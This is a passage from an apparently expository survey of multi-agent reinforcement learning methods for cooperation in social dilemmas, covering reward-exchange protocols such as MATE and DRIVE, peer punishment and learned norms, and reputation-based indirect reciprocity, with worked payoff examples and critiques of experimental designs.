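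A token can also be too large, which the formula doesn't show. If red takes a blue coin in the four-agent example and the token is 4, blue's result is −2 + 4 = 2, so blue accepts. Red then learns from 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, more than the 8 it would get if no one took the coin, although taking it lowered the group's total reward by 1. In four-agent Coin, Phan and colleagues tried tokens from 0.25 to 4, and only a token of 1 earned the group more than random actions did. With larger tokens, a single agent often "bribed" the others to move elsewhere and collected the coins itself. In Harvest, a wider range of tokens worked well, from 0.5 to 2. With a token of 4, agents within sight of one another gained more by exchanging tokens while doing nothing else than by collecting apples.

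One remedy is to let agents work out the token themselves. In *MEDIATE* (Altmann, Winter and colleagues, 2024), each agent adjusted its token as its value estimate changed, then averaged it with the others' tokens without revealing its own. The averaging was useful because two agents with tokens of 1 and 2 cooperated less than two agents that both used 1 or both used 2. In a Coin game with scaled-down rewards, the better of two MEDIATE versions had an own-coin rate of 97 per cent over eight runs, compared with 69 per cent for MATE with a token of 1 and 50 per cent for independent learners. In Harvest, however, its total was 1,232, compared with 1,220 for independent learners, a difference well within the reported spread.

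In *Social Influence-Based Mutual Acknowledgement Token Exchange (Student Abstract)*, Mizuno, Namikoshi and Sakurai (2026) describe another adaptive version of MATE, in which agents share their improvement signals and penalise themselves in response to inequality. They report that it outperformed MATE with four agents.

### Exchanging differences in reward

Dynamic Reward Incentives for Variable Exchange (DRIVE), the protocol that Altmann and colleagues proposed in January 2026, has no token to set. An agent whose prediction error is zero or more sends its latest reward, $u_i$, to its neighbours as a request. Each neighbour $j$ subtracts that number from $\bar u_j$, its own average reward so far in the current epoch, and returns the difference:

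$$\Delta_{ij}=\bar u_j-u_i.$$

The difference is negative if the sender has just earned more than the neighbour has been earning. The sender adds the lowest difference it receives to its reward. An agent that has answered requests subtracts the lowest difference it sent. Agent $i$ therefore learns from

$$u_i+\min_j\Delta_{ij}-\min_j\Delta_{ji},$$

where a term is zero if there was no such exchange.

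Suppose A keeps defecting while B keeps cooperating, so B's average reward has fallen to S = 0. A receives T = 3 and sends that number to B. B is doing worse than expected, so it sends no request of its own, but it returns 0 − 3 = −3. A then learns from 3 − 3 = 0 and B from 0 + 3 = 3, so DRIVE has swapped T and S. Against a cooperator, an agent now gets 2 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. Against a defector, it gets 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Mutual cooperation still gives each agent 2, and mutual defection still gives each 1, because the differences are zero once each agent's average matches its usual reward.

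The swap happens only if A defects repeatedly. If A defects once after a long run of mutual cooperation, B's average is still about 2 and B returns −1. A then learns from a reward of 2, the same as if it had cooperated. The penalty grows only as B's average falls. Altmann and colleagues chose the average so that a single unlucky step would not trigger a large transfer.

In general, if A sends a request and receives none, its own reward cancels out:

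$$u_A+(\bar u_B-u_A)=\bar u_B.$$

A learns from B's average or, if it has several neighbours, from the lowest average among them, so the penalty is not diluted in a large group. DRIVE also penalises success that harmed nobody. An agent that eats an apple no other agent could reach earns 1, but it learns from 0.3 if its only neighbour has averaged 0.3.

DRIVE withstands rescaling because the differences change along with the rewards. Suppose that in some epoch every reward $u$ becomes $cu+b$, with $c$ above zero. Then

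$$(c\bar u_j+b)-(cu_i+b)=c(\bar u_j-u_i).$$

The shift $b$ cancels in the difference, which is multiplied by $c$, like the rewards. The shaped reward therefore becomes $c$ times its old value plus $b$, so cooperating remains the better choice. The proof in the paper's main text loosely applies the shift to the difference as well, but the appendix has the correct step.

Altmann and colleagues then normalise the returns to remove both $c$ and $b$, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. In an episode of fixed length, this removes $c$ exactly but $b$ only approximately, because returns near the end contain fewer shifted rewards. The only shift in their experiments was 0.001.

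The argument also requires $c$ and $b$ to be the same for every agent. If A's rewards were ten times B's, mutual cooperation would give A 20 and B 2, and B would return −18 every round even though neither agent had defected.

### Training while the rewards change

Altmann and colleagues trained agents in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in Coin with two and four agents, and in twelve-agent Harvest. They ran each condition 20 times for 4,000 epochs, with ten episodes per epoch. With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE were the most cooperative methods in Coin and Harvest, with DRIVE slightly ahead in four-agent Coin and MATE in Harvest.

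They then repeated the training with four schedules that changed the size of the rewards. MATE kept its token of 1 throughout.

| Rewards during training | DRIVE | MATE |
|---|---|---|
| Grow steadily to 5 times their size | Little effect | Held in Harvest, lost cooperation elsewhere |
| Shrink to about 2 per cent | Little effect | Lost cooperation in all four games |
| Start at 10 times, then rise by 1 every 1,000 epochs | Little effect | Lost cooperation in all four games |
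| Rise and fall in shrinking waves, touching zero three times | Brief dips, then recovery | Lost cooperation in all four games and did not recover from dips |

The dips in DRIVE came in epochs when the rewards were almost zero and the four payoffs could hardly be told apart, so no method could have found a dilemma to solve.

LIO maintained its cooperation under all four schedules in four-agent Coin but lost much of it in the other games. It may have had little cooperation to lose in four-agent Coin, where its own-coin rate in the 2024 experiments by Phan and colleagues was only slightly above that of agents with gifting. Inequity-averse agents never did better than independent learners in either version of Coin. MATE's success with growing rewards in Harvest fits the finding that it works with a wider range of token sizes in that game, but it is still surprising. By the end, the token's value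 relative to the rewards had fallen to a fifth of what it was at the start, which is below that of the smallest token in the earlier test.

All the methods used normalised returns, so the schedules had essentially no effect on independent learners. The losses therefore came from incentives that no longer matched the rewards. In some cases MATE did worse than independent learning. But the comparison gives DRIVE an advantage, because MATE's token and LIO's maximum gift stayed at values chosen for the original rewards. The experiments show that a fixed token is fragile when rewards change, but they did not include MEDIATE, so they do not show that DRIVE is better than an adaptive token.

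### Agents that break the protocol

These results come from groups in which every agent followed the protocol. Phan and colleagues also tested MATE with one agent that broke it. In separate tests, that agent ignored the protocol completely, sent no tokens, or ignored the responses to its tokens. In four-agent Coin, all three changes lowered the group's reward, with the largest drop when the agent ignored the protocol completely, but the groups still did better than independent learners. In twelve-agent Harvest, none of the changes made a noticeable difference.

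Phan and colleagues attribute this to communication, which is local in Harvest and reaches everyone in Coin. But the rule-breaker also made up a quarter of the group in Coin and only a twelfth in Harvest. The measures cover the whole group, so they don't show whether the rule-breaker earned more than its peers.

The results for lost messages were similar. Each act of sending or receiving failed independently with a set probability. In Coin, cooperation fell once that probability reached 10 per cent, while in Harvest it persisted at failure probabilities up to 40 per cent. A token and its response need four successful acts, so at 40 per cent only about 13 per cent of exchanges between two agents were complete ($0.6^4$). At 80 per cent, MATE's performance in Harvest dropped sharply, and rewards were less equal than among agents acting at random.

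Altmann and colleagues analysed rule-breaking in DRIVE on paper but did not test it in training. A defector that sends no request escapes the penalty and keeps T, while the cooperator is left with S. In a pair, the same happens if the cooperator doesn't respond. They argue that staying silent brings no stable advantage, which is right if the other agent is honest and keeps learning. If B defects silently, A gets 0 for cooperating and at least 1 for defecting, so A learns to defect and B's payoff falls from 3 to 1.

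Silence combined with false responses is more dangerous. Suppose B always defects, sends no requests, and responds with −3 whenever A defects. A then gets 1 − 3 = −2 for defecting and 0 for cooperating, so A learns to cooperate and B can keep earning 3 a round.

False responses can also do harm in larger groups. Because DRIVE uses the minimum, one false response of −100 outweighs any number of honest ones, although Altmann and colleagues suggest that DRIVE can cope as long as most responses are truthful. Using the minimum protects a single exploited neighbour, but it also lets a single liar penalise everyone within reach.

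Agents that estimate their peers' outcomes for themselves, like those of Mohamed and colleagues, would not have to rely on such reports.

DRIVE can penalise a defector only if the defector sends a request and at least one neighbour responds truthfully. To cover every possible defector, every agent, compliant or not, needs at least one compliant neighbour. Altmann and colleagues call a group of compliant agents that meets this condition a dominating set, but the usual definition is weaker because it doesn't require members of the set to have a neighbour in it.

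In a star network of five agents, one central agent is connected to four others, which have no links to each other. This group can tolerate three agents that never respond truthfully, not four as the paper's formula implies. The central agent alone is a dominating set, but if only it complies, nobody can penalise it for defecting, so at least one outer agent must comply too. Even then, an agent that defects and sends no requests goes unpunished.

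### Why a selfish agent would take part

The four questions about feedback mechanisms have similar answers for the two protocols, and the last one is the hardest.

| | MATE | DRIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges? | Every neighbour that receives a token | Every neighbour that receives a request, with the lowest response deciding |
| By what rule? | Whether its own situation is at least as good as expected, counting the token | Its average reward minus the sender's latest reward |
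| Why does the recipient care? | The protocol adds tokens and responses to its reward | The protocol adds the difference to its reward |
| Why does the giver bother? | The protocol makes it respond, and tokens cost it nothing | The protocol makes it respond, and it gains when it penalises the sender |

MATE creates its tokens without deducting them from any agent's reward. With two agents, DRIVE moves reward from one to the other, so the transfers could be made with real payments. With more agents, gains and losses no longer balance. If one defector exploits two cooperators, each with an average reward of 0, the defector loses 3 but each cooperator gains 3.

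A selfish agent has a reason to refuse either protocol, since both reduce what it gets for defecting on a cooperator. The best reply is that the agent's owner decides, and the owner can compare what agents earn from the environment after training. Suppose two owners in the Prisoner's Dilemma must each install the whole protocol or none of it. If both install it and their agents learn to cooperate, each earns 2 per round. If either refuses, there is no complete exchange, both agents learn independently, and each earns 1. Installing the protocol therefore leaves an owner no worse off if the other refuses, and better off by 1 per round if the other accepts. The owner does give up a chance to exploit the other agent, but that chance would not have lasted.

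This reply fails if an owner can install only part of the protocol, because an agent that sends false responses could earn 3, as B did. It is also weaker in large groups, where the other agents can keep cooperating without the one that refuses, so its owner may get the benefits without accepting the penalties. Owners would need a way to check one another's software, or a shared platform that calculates everyone's rewards. Either would bring back some of the central supervision that peer feedback is supposed to replace.

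## Letting agents punish one another and learn shared norms

Both protocols require someone to install the same rules in every agent. For much of history, human groups relied instead on members who chose to punish wrongdoers. Learning agents could also punish one another, but an agent needs a reason to punish, and the group has to agree on what deserves punishment.

### The second-order free-rider problem

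Suppose five agents play a public goods game. Each can put 1 point into a pool, the experimenter triples the pool, and all five split it equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its own point, so it loses 0.4 and each of the others gains 0.6. If everyone contributes, each agent gains 2 points overall. If one agent, E, contributes nothing and the other four still contribute, E gains 2.4 and the others gain 1.4 each.

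A fine of 0.5 is more than the 0.4 that E saves, so suppose it makes E contribute in the next round. Suppose also that imposing the fine costs 0.8. The table compares each agent's position after that round with its position if nobody had punished E.

| Who pays the 0.8 | Each agent that pays | Each contributor that doesn't | E | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One contributor | −0.2 | +0.6 | −0.9 | +0.7 |
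| All four, equally | +0.4 | None | −0.9 | +0.7 |

The group gains either way, but an agent that pays alone ends up worse off. If the other three will cover the cost anyway, the fourth gains 0.6 by staying out and 0.4 by joining in. This is the second-order free-rider problem. A second-order free rider contributes but leaves the punishing to others, while a first-order free rider withholds its contribution. If one fine kept E contributing for two rounds, an agent could pay the whole cost and still gain 0.4. It would gain 1.2 if someone else paid, so choosing who punishes becomes a game of Chicken.

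An agent that punishes others for failing to punish also makes itself worse off, so it still has a reason to leave the punishing to others. This problem remains when reputations guide the punishment or when language models carry it out. Most experiments with learning agents avoid it by rewarding agents for punishing or by giving them no choice.

### When punishing pays

Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, tested two levels of payment. Populations of five Q-learning agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds each. In direct punishment, each player decided after each round whether to punish its partner. In third-party punishment, a randomly chosen outsider made that decision. Each population used direct punishment, third-party punishment or both, and its agents either chose partners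 by a public reputation score or met at random. Dasgupta and Musolesi ran each of the six conditions 20 times.

An agent that punished another lost 10 points, and its target lost 3. If the target had defected, the punisher got back 7 points under one reward scheme, a net loss of 3, and 12 under the other, a net gain of 2. All populations learned to cooperate when punishing defectors brought a net gain, but none learned to punish or cooperate when it brought a net loss. Most of the reward came from the experimenter, since the target lost only 3 points.

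Dasgupta and Musolesi conclude that reputation and partner choice do not solve the second-order free-rider problem for such agents, but their design made it hard for agents to learn to punish for the sake of reputation. Punishing a defector improved an agent's reputation, which could lead others to choose it as a partner in a later episode. However, each agent used a separate network to decide whether to punish, and that network saw only the two players' last moves, so it had little information to connect a later benefit to an earlier punishment.

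With the net gain, the conditions ranked in opposite orders for cooperation and reward.

| | Cooperation at the end | Group reward at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Direct punishment | Lowest | Highest |
| Third-party punishment | Higher | Lower |
| Both | Highest, and reached soonest | Lowest |

Populations with direct punishment often punished cooperators at first, and defection stayed high until about episode 350. Because defectors were so common, the agents learned to punish only them, and had little reason to punish anyone once cooperation spread. Populations with third-party punishment cooperated sooner but never stopped punishing cooperators. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that defectors became rare before every agent had learned to tell them from cooperators. At these payoffs, an agent that punishes without checking gains more reward than it loses only if more than five in six of its targets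 are defectors.

Two features of the set-up make the ranking harder to interpret. The punishment network made at least 20 per cent of its choices at random, so an agent that had learned never to punish a cooperator would still do so about one time in ten, and each mistake removed 13 points. Populations with both kinds of punishment had twice as many occasions for such mistakes, which would lower their reward whatever the agents had learned. Agents with third-party punishment also saw reputations when choosing whether to cooperate, while those with only direct punishment did not. Dasgupta and Musolesi gave each condition the inputs that worked best for it, so the conditions differed in what agents could see as well as in who punished.

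### Practising on a pointless rule

A punisher can also take its reward from the offender. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) used this arrangement to study how agents learn to enforce rules. The agents collect berries of many colours, one of which is poisonous. An agent normally earns 4 points per berry, but starting 100 steps after it eats a poisonous one, it earns only 1. The delay makes it hard to learn which berry caused the harm. A taboo on the poisonous berries can help because punishment may come long before the poison takes effect.

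*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, the 2020 preprint of the study, describes three versions. The first has no taboo. In the second, an agent that eats the poisonous berry changes colour, which only the other agents can see. An agent that hits another with a beam loses 20 points, and the target loses 35. If the target has changed colour, the shooter also receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15. Shooting therefore gains points on average only if at least 57 per cent of hits land on offenders.

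The third version also makes one harmless berry taboo, and agents that eat it change colour in the same way. If agents at first eat all 24 types equally often, one berry in 12 now leads to a colour change instead of one in 24. That gives the other agents about twice as many chances to learn to spot, approach and aim at an offender.

The taboo on poison helped agents avoid it, and Köster and colleagues found that the pointless taboo raised overall returns further. In the preprint, this benefit appears in the middle stages of learning, which makes sense if the extra rule mainly provides practice. After agents have acquired the skill, the rule still makes them avoid a perfectly good food, and the group still loses 20 points whenever someone punishes an offender.

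Dasgupta and Musolesi object that this game contained no conflict between individual and group interests, because berries were plentiful and the poison harmed only the agent that ate it. The experiment is good evidence that extra rules can help agents learn more quickly to enforce and obey rules, but it does not test whether the extra rules help with a social dilemma.

### Learning what the group disapproves of

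In both of those experiments, the environment's rules determined what counted as an offence. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) had agents learn this from one another in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*. Whenever a peer is within range of an agent's beam, the agent has an opportunity to sanction it. Firing counts as disapproval and not firing as approval. All agents receive a record of every opportunity, including what the potential punisher saw and whether it fired.

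Each agent uses these records to train its own classifier, a neural network that takes in a view of a peer and predicts whether the group would disapprove. The prediction determines an extra reward:

$$\text{extra reward}=\begin{cases}+\alpha & \text{if the agent fires and the prediction is at least } 0.5\\ -\beta & \text{if it fires and the prediction is below } 0.5\\ 0 & \text{if it does not fire.}\end{cases}$$

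In the main experiments, the penalty $\beta$ was twice the bonus $\alpha$. The agents learn which conduct to punish, but the designer gives them the incentive to punish. The bonus avoids the second-order free-rider problem because an agent can gain from punishing even if the target never changes its behaviour.

The classifier's output can pass the threshold even when agents rarely punish free riders. According to the appendix, the training procedure gives disapprovals and approvals equal total weight, although disapprovals are much rarer. Suppose agents fire on 100 of 10,000 opportunities. Free riders are the target in 20 of those 100 cases (20 per cent) and in 990 of the 9,900 cases where nobody fires (10 per cent). For a free rider, an ideal classifier therefore outputs 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1) ≈ 0.67. Agents then earn a bonus for firing at free riders, even though the group has fired at them in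 only about 2 per cent of cases. A slight tendency in early, mostly random behaviour can therefore grow into a norm.

Vinitsky and colleagues chose two games in which agents must agree on a task as well as do their share of it. In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents replant berry patches in red, green or blue, and each colour grows faster the more patches it occupies. Half the agents get double reward from red berries and half from green, and none prefers blue. Planting earns no reward. In a version of Cleanup, the river contains two kinds of pollution, and apples grow only if the agents concentrate on removing one of them. Both games begin with a start-up problem, in which agents have little reason to work because too few others are working towards the same goal. Later, agents are tempted to leave the work to others. An agent's colour shows its latest work, and grey usually indicates a free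 rider.

The classifier agents did better than ordinary learners at both stages. On average over 20 runs of Allelopathic Harvest, one colour came to fill more than half the patches, and the group's return rose even after subtracting punishment losses. Over ten runs of Cleanup, the agents concentrated on one kind of pollution and again earned more. These returns exclude the designed bonus. The agents fired about as often as ordinary learners in Allelopathic Harvest and more often in Cleanup, so the improvement came from a change in whom they hit. In Allelopathic Harvest, agents that planted the dominant colour became less likely to be hit than free riders, which gave free riders a reason to start planting.

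To sustain the norm, Vinitsky and colleagues also had to stop training the classifiers after 50 million steps. When they let training continue in Cleanup, the group's return rose sharply at first and then declined. They could not establish why. The classifiers may forget how to classify behaviour that no longer occurs, which lets free riding return. Or, because some shots still hit cooperators, the classifiers may learn to label cooperators as deserving punishment. Freezing the classifiers avoids both problems but prevents the group from adopting a better norm later.

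Agents improved less when each classifier was trained only on sanctions its own agent had observed, rather than on public records. Setting both the bonus and the penalty to 0.9 also reduced the return slightly, though it stayed above that of ordinary learners. A useful further control would give agents the same bonus for firing at random moments, to test how much of the gain depends on agents agreeing about whom to punish.

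### Leaving agents no choice

A designer can also avoid the second-order free-rider problem by making punishment automatic. *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (Yaman, Leibo and colleagues, 2022) studies agents on a grid that repeatedly choose a role and learn which one gives the most reward. In one game, hunters earn up to 6 points if enough neighbours also hunt, and foragers earn less but need no help. Cleaners and soldiers earn nothing, but without them waste and attacks can reduce everyone else's reward to zero. Selfish learners all end up foraging.

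Yaman and colleagues then give the whole group one table of sanctions, which sets how much an agent in each role must give to, or take from, a neighbour in each other role. An evolutionary process makes small changes to the table and keeps those that raise the group's average payoff, minus a penalty for each rule. One table that emerged had two rules: hunters take 1.45 points from foragers and give 0.60 to cleaners. A cleaner surrounded by eight hunters could receive up to 4.8 points, while a hunter with one cleaner nearby gives up only 0.6. These sanctions transfer reward instead of destroying it, so they work partly as gifts.

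Groups with evolved sanctions came closer to the best known arrangement of roles than groups of selfish agents or of agents built to care about their neighbours. Evolution was less reliable in a second game, where herders share a pasture. When extra rules were penalised, it found sanctions that kept the pasture alive in only 4 of 30 runs in one setting and 7 of 30 in another. The agents learn their own roles, but the table of sanctions is closer to a law than to peer judgement, because evolution selects it by the group's payoff and every agent has to apply it.

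*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, May 2026) presents the most recent of these methods, which decides automatically whether to punish and how hard. It first trains a network in each agent to predict which of a peer's actions would most reduce that agent's own reward. The network assigns a probability to each of the peer's possible actions, and an action counts as defection if its probability is higher than it would be if all were equally likely. The fine is proportional to that probability, and the most harmful action receives the full fine.

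The agent then punishes defection with a probability that depends on whether earlier fines worked:

$$p=1-\frac{\text{earlier periods in which punishment failed}}{\text{earlier periods judged}}.$$

Roughly, punishment counts as failing in a period if the peer defects often and at least as often as before. If it failed in three of four periods, the agent punishes only a quarter of later defections. This reduces the cost of fining a peer that will not change.

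In the public goods game described earlier, an agent that contributes loses 0.4 but avoids a fine of $\delta$ from each of the four others. Contributing is therefore better when $4\delta>0.4$, or $\delta>0.1$. In the experiments, agents cooperated fully when $\delta$ was 0.3 or more, even if the punisher lost as much as 1.4 by imposing a full fine. When $\delta$ was 0.2, they cooperated fully only if the punisher lost 0.4 or less. The condition $\delta>0.1$ leaves out the punisher's loss, which evidently made learning harder when fines were small.

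Tang and colleagues tested the method in Coin, Snowdrift, Foraging and a four-agent Stag Hunt. In Snowdrift, an agent that clears snow loses 4 points, and all four agents get 6. In Foraging, some of the 12 agents can pick forbidden berries worth 4 points, but doing so permanently reduces the value of common berries from 3 points to 1. The table gives the group's environment reward over five runs.

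| | Coin | Snowdrift | Stag Hunt | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24.6 | 119.6 | 19.0 | 439.3 |
| Always punishes defection | 24.6 | 119.5 | 19.0 | 438.8 |
| Untrained predictor | 0.0 | 31.8 | 0.0 | 60.6 |

The trained predictor accounts for nearly all the improvement. Adapting the probability made almost no difference, because agents that learn from fines soon stop defecting, which leaves little to punish. Adapting it reduced wasted punishment only in tests against scripted agents that kept defecting. The table also leaves out the reward agents lost by being fined and by imposing fines, so it understates the group's losses while it was learning to cooperate.

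Independent learners with punishment as an ordinary action failed to cooperate in any of the four games. Agents that Tang and colleagues trained to maximise the group's reward, with a separate network for punishing, also failed. Those agents had no selfish reason to avoid punishing, which suggests that learning whom to punish is a separate problem from motivating agents to punish.

Tang and colleagues call it "clearly unrealistic" to assume that punishers profit directly, and in their method punishing lowers the punisher's own reward. But agents cannot choose to avoid this loss, because the formula applies punishments automatically. Punishment is also scaled relative to the worst thing a peer can do to an agent, so that action draws the full punishment even if it barely reduces the agent's reward.

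The methods answer the four questions about feedback as follows.

| | Paid punishment | Classifier agents | Sanctions by role | Adaptive punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges? | The punisher, using offences that the environment defines | Each agent's classifier | A table that the whole group shares | Each agent's predictor |
| By what rule? | A learned one: punish when it pays | Whether the group has tended to punish similar conduct | The roles of both agents | How much the action hurts the judge |
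| Why does the recipient care? | It loses points | It loses time and, after a second hit, 10 points | It gains or loses reward | It pays a fine |
| Why does the giver bother? | It makes a profit | The designer adds a bonus | It has no choice | It has no choice |

### More cooperation and less reward

Punishment lowers the payoffs of both the punisher and the punished, so a group can cooperate more and still end up with a lower total payoff. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions*, from August 2026, compares punishment with reward. Its model is evolutionary and does not use reinforcement learning. Each agent has one of four fixed strategies: defect, only cooperate, cooperate and punish defectors, or cooperate and reward other cooperators. More successful strategies spread.

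Let $y$ be the share of defectors and $\epsilon$ the cost of one punishment or reward. When agents meet at random, the average payoffs are

$$\text{punisher}=\text{plain cooperator}-\epsilon y,\qquad \text{rewarder}=\text{plain cooperator}-\epsilon(1-y).$$

Plain cooperators are the second-order free riders here. They benefit from punishment without carrying it out, and they earn more than punishers as long as any defectors remain. The equations also show that punishers lose more than rewarders while a group is learning to cooperate, and less once it has learned. If each act of punishment or reward lowers the agent's own payoff by 0.6, then with 90 per cent defectors a punisher loses 0.54 per meeting and a rewarder 0.06. With 10 per cent defectors, the figures are reversed.

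In simulations with 10,000 agents on a grid, punishment increased cooperation most, but reward increased total payoff more. Defectors survived at every setting. Cooperation rose when an outside institution subsidised cooperators who punished, while subsidising plain cooperators had little effect and sometimes lowered it.

The advantage of reward over punishment depends partly on the assumption that rewards are not zero-sum. If the giver loses 1 point and the recipient gains 2, each reward adds a point to the group's total. The ranking may also change with learning agents, because a designer can give them a bonus that keeps them punishing at a loss. Still, the experiments by Dasgupta and Musolesi showed the same split between cooperation and earnings, with the most cooperative populations earning the least.

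A fine helps the group only if it changes behaviour enough to make up for the points it destroys. In the public goods example, fining E destroys 1.3 points, and E's contribution then adds 2 points per round, so the group recovers the loss in one round. But full cooperation is worth only 10 points per round to the whole group, so eight mistaken fines of that size per round would cancel the entire gain.

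### Punished cooperators and harmful norms

Agents may also punish cooperators for reasons other than mistakes. Where agents choose their partners, an agent may gain by damaging a rival's standing. A designed bonus can also lead agents to punish just to receive it. When Tang and colleagues used classifier agents as a comparison in Coin, both agents ended up punishing every action, collecting the bonus but never learning to collect coins. If a classifier keeps learning, this behaviour can sustain itself, because each punishment becomes further evidence that the group disapproves.

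Penalties can sustain almost any behaviour, including behaviour that helps nobody. If doing a pointless chore lowers an agent's score by 1 point and skipping it brings a 2-point penalty, every agent does better by complying. An observer would then see full compliance and no penalties, even though each agent loses 1 point per round.

The blue berries in Allelopathic Harvest are a milder case. In some runs, the agents settled on blue, which none of them preferred, and punishing those who planted other colours helped to keep it in place. For a rough estimate of the effect on reward, suppose a colour's growth rate is proportional to its share of the patches, and count the group's average reward from an all-blue field as 1. An all-red field would give 1.5, because half the agents get double reward from red. A field split equally between the three colours would give only about 0.44, because everything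 grows more slowly. The blue norm is therefore much better than no norm but much worse than a red one. A comparison with ordinary learners would show the gain over having no norm, but not the shortfall relative to red.

Some norms that look pointless are useful. In the pasture game, Yaman and colleagues found that sanctions led some agents to become workers even when workers had no effect on how fast the grass grew. Those agents took places that would otherwise have gone to herders, which protected the pasture from overgrazing.

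## Using reputation and gossip as feedback

An agent that fines a wrongdoer usually loses reward by doing so, but one that refuses to help a wrongdoer keeps the reward it would have given up by helping. Agents can therefore punish wrongdoers at little loss to themselves by refusing to help them, provided that reputation shows how a stranger has treated others. The resulting form of cooperation is called indirect reciprocity, in which A helps B and C later helps A because of it. In direct reciprocity, such as tit-for-tat, B returns the help.

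### How observers assign reputations

Most work on indirect reciprocity uses the donation game. One agent, the donor, can give up a payoff of $c$ to give another agent a larger benefit $b$. An observer then marks the donor as good or bad according to an assessment rule, also known as a social norm. The simplest rules depend only on whether the donor helped and whether the recipient was good or bad. That makes four cases, each with two possible verdicts, so there are 16 such rules.

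*Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024) describes four well-known rules for assigning reputations. Three interactions are enough to tell them apart. Everyone starts with a good reputation. A refuses to help B, then C refuses to help A, then D helps A. The table gives each donor's new reputation under each rule.

| Assessment rule | A refuses B (good) | C refuses A (bad) | D helps A (bad) |
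|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Bad | Good | Good |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Under image scoring, a donor's reputation depends only on its own action. C loses its good reputation if it refuses to help A, a defector, so it has a reason to help A, and the second-order free-rider problem returns. Under stern judging, C keeps both its good reputation and the payoff it would have given up by helping, while D loses its good reputation for helping an agent with a bad one.

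A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a few agents using a different one always do worse than the rest of the population. Helping agents with a good reputation and refusing those with a bad one is stable under the stern judging rule, but refusing everyone is stable under every rule, because a good reputation brings no benefit if nobody acts on it. *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021) compares this situation to a Stag Hunt, which has one good equilibrium and one bad one.

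### Learning under a given rule

Anastassacos and colleagues had ten Q-learning agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner $b$. The agents met in random pairs, and a central observer applied stern judging to both players. The agents didn't reach the cooperative equilibrium that exists in this setting. Over 20 runs with $b=5$, they cooperated hardly more than under a rule that marks everyone as bad, and even with $b=10$ they cooperated only about 40 per cent of the time. An evolutionary model, in which agents copy successful strategies, predicts as much as 70 per cent cooperation at $b=5$.

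Cooperation appeared suddenly when two of the ten agents followed a fixed strategy of cooperating only with good partners. A rough calculation explains why it took two. Suppose the learners all defect. A learner that cooperates with a good partner loses 1 but has a good reputation in the next round. With $k$ fixed agents, it then has a $k/9$ chance of meeting one and receiving 5. The expected gain is 0.56 with one fixed agent, less than the loss of 1, and 1.11 with two. Fixed agents had no such effect under the rule that marks everyone as bad.

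Anastassacos and colleagues also tried adding to each agent's reward the payoff it would get against a copy of itself. This rewards cooperation, because two copies that cooperate both gain. It raised cooperation to 75 per cent at most, because the labels "good" and "bad" had no preset meaning for the agents. Some learned to cooperate with partners labelled good, and others with partners labelled bad.

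The agents did worse when they also had to learn how to judge. A randomly chosen agent assessed each pair and received no reward for it. With half the population fixed, the learners cooperated only about 30 per cent of the time. Adding the copy payoff raised this to 80 per cent, and the agents then usually settled on image scoring instead of stern judging. Image scoring may be easier to agree on because it ignores the partner's reputation.

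Smit and Santos (2024), in *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity*, tested whether cooperation would extend to everyone. They divided 50 Q-learning agents into a majority of 45 and a minority of five, with $b=10$ and $c=1$. Agents could see whether a partner belonged to their own group, and the assessment rule could differ for interactions within and between groups. Smit and Santos measured fairness as the worse-off group's average payoff divided by the better-off group's.

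Stern judging for all interactions produced high cooperation and fairness over 50 runs. When Smit and Santos used stern judging within groups and image scoring between them, some populations were cooperative and fair, but often only the majority benefited. Agents can therefore cooperate a lot while excluding a tenth of the population, which would be hard to detect from the cooperation rate alone.

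In their mathematical analysis, Smit and Santos found that a minority cannot sustain cooperation even among its own members if the majority defects, but a majority can cooperate without the minority. This may be because a minority agent meets another minority agent in only 4 of 49 encounters. At $b=10$, a good reputation within the minority therefore earns an agent about 0.8 per encounter as a recipient, which is less than the cost of 1 for helping. For a majority agent, the corresponding figure is about 9.

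These agents also had help that the agents in Anastassacos and colleagues' study lacked. When an agent received a donation, the algorithm credited it to the agent's own last action as a donor, which had determined its reputation. The designer had therefore already linked helping to being helped, which may explain part of the better result.

### Learning the rule itself

In Learning with Reputation Reward (LR2), each agent learns one policy for playing and another for judging. Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed 400 such agents on a grid, where each plays with four neighbours. The neighbours' judgements form a reputation $P$ between 0 and 1, and the agent learns from

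$$\beta r+(1-\beta)Pr,$$

where $r$ is its environment reward. A bad reputation therefore shrinks whatever the agent earns. The judging policy learns much as a LIO giver does, through the effect of its judgements on the neighbours' next policies. Its aim is to improve what the agent earns from each neighbour compared with the average neighbour. (The printed formula adds up these differences over all neighbours, which always gives zero, so the comparison presumably applies to each neighbour separately.)

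Ren and colleagues also ran a version in which agents could see reputations but earned nothing from their own reputations. The table gives the share of agents cooperating in two Prisoner's Dilemmas. In both, mutual cooperation earns 1 and mutual defection earns 0.

| | Mild dilemma ($T=1.1$, $S=-0.1$) | Harder dilemma ($T=1.3$, $S=-0.3$) |
|---|---|---|
| No reputation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Reputation visible only | 0.95 | 0.00 |
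| LR2 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

In the mild dilemma, seeing reputations was almost enough. In the harder one, cooperation depended on the reward that the designer attached to reputation.

With that reward, an agent does better by cooperating only if it already has cooperating neighbours. Suppose $\beta$ is one half, cooperators have a reputation of 1 and defectors have 0. The shaped rewards in the harder dilemma are then as follows.

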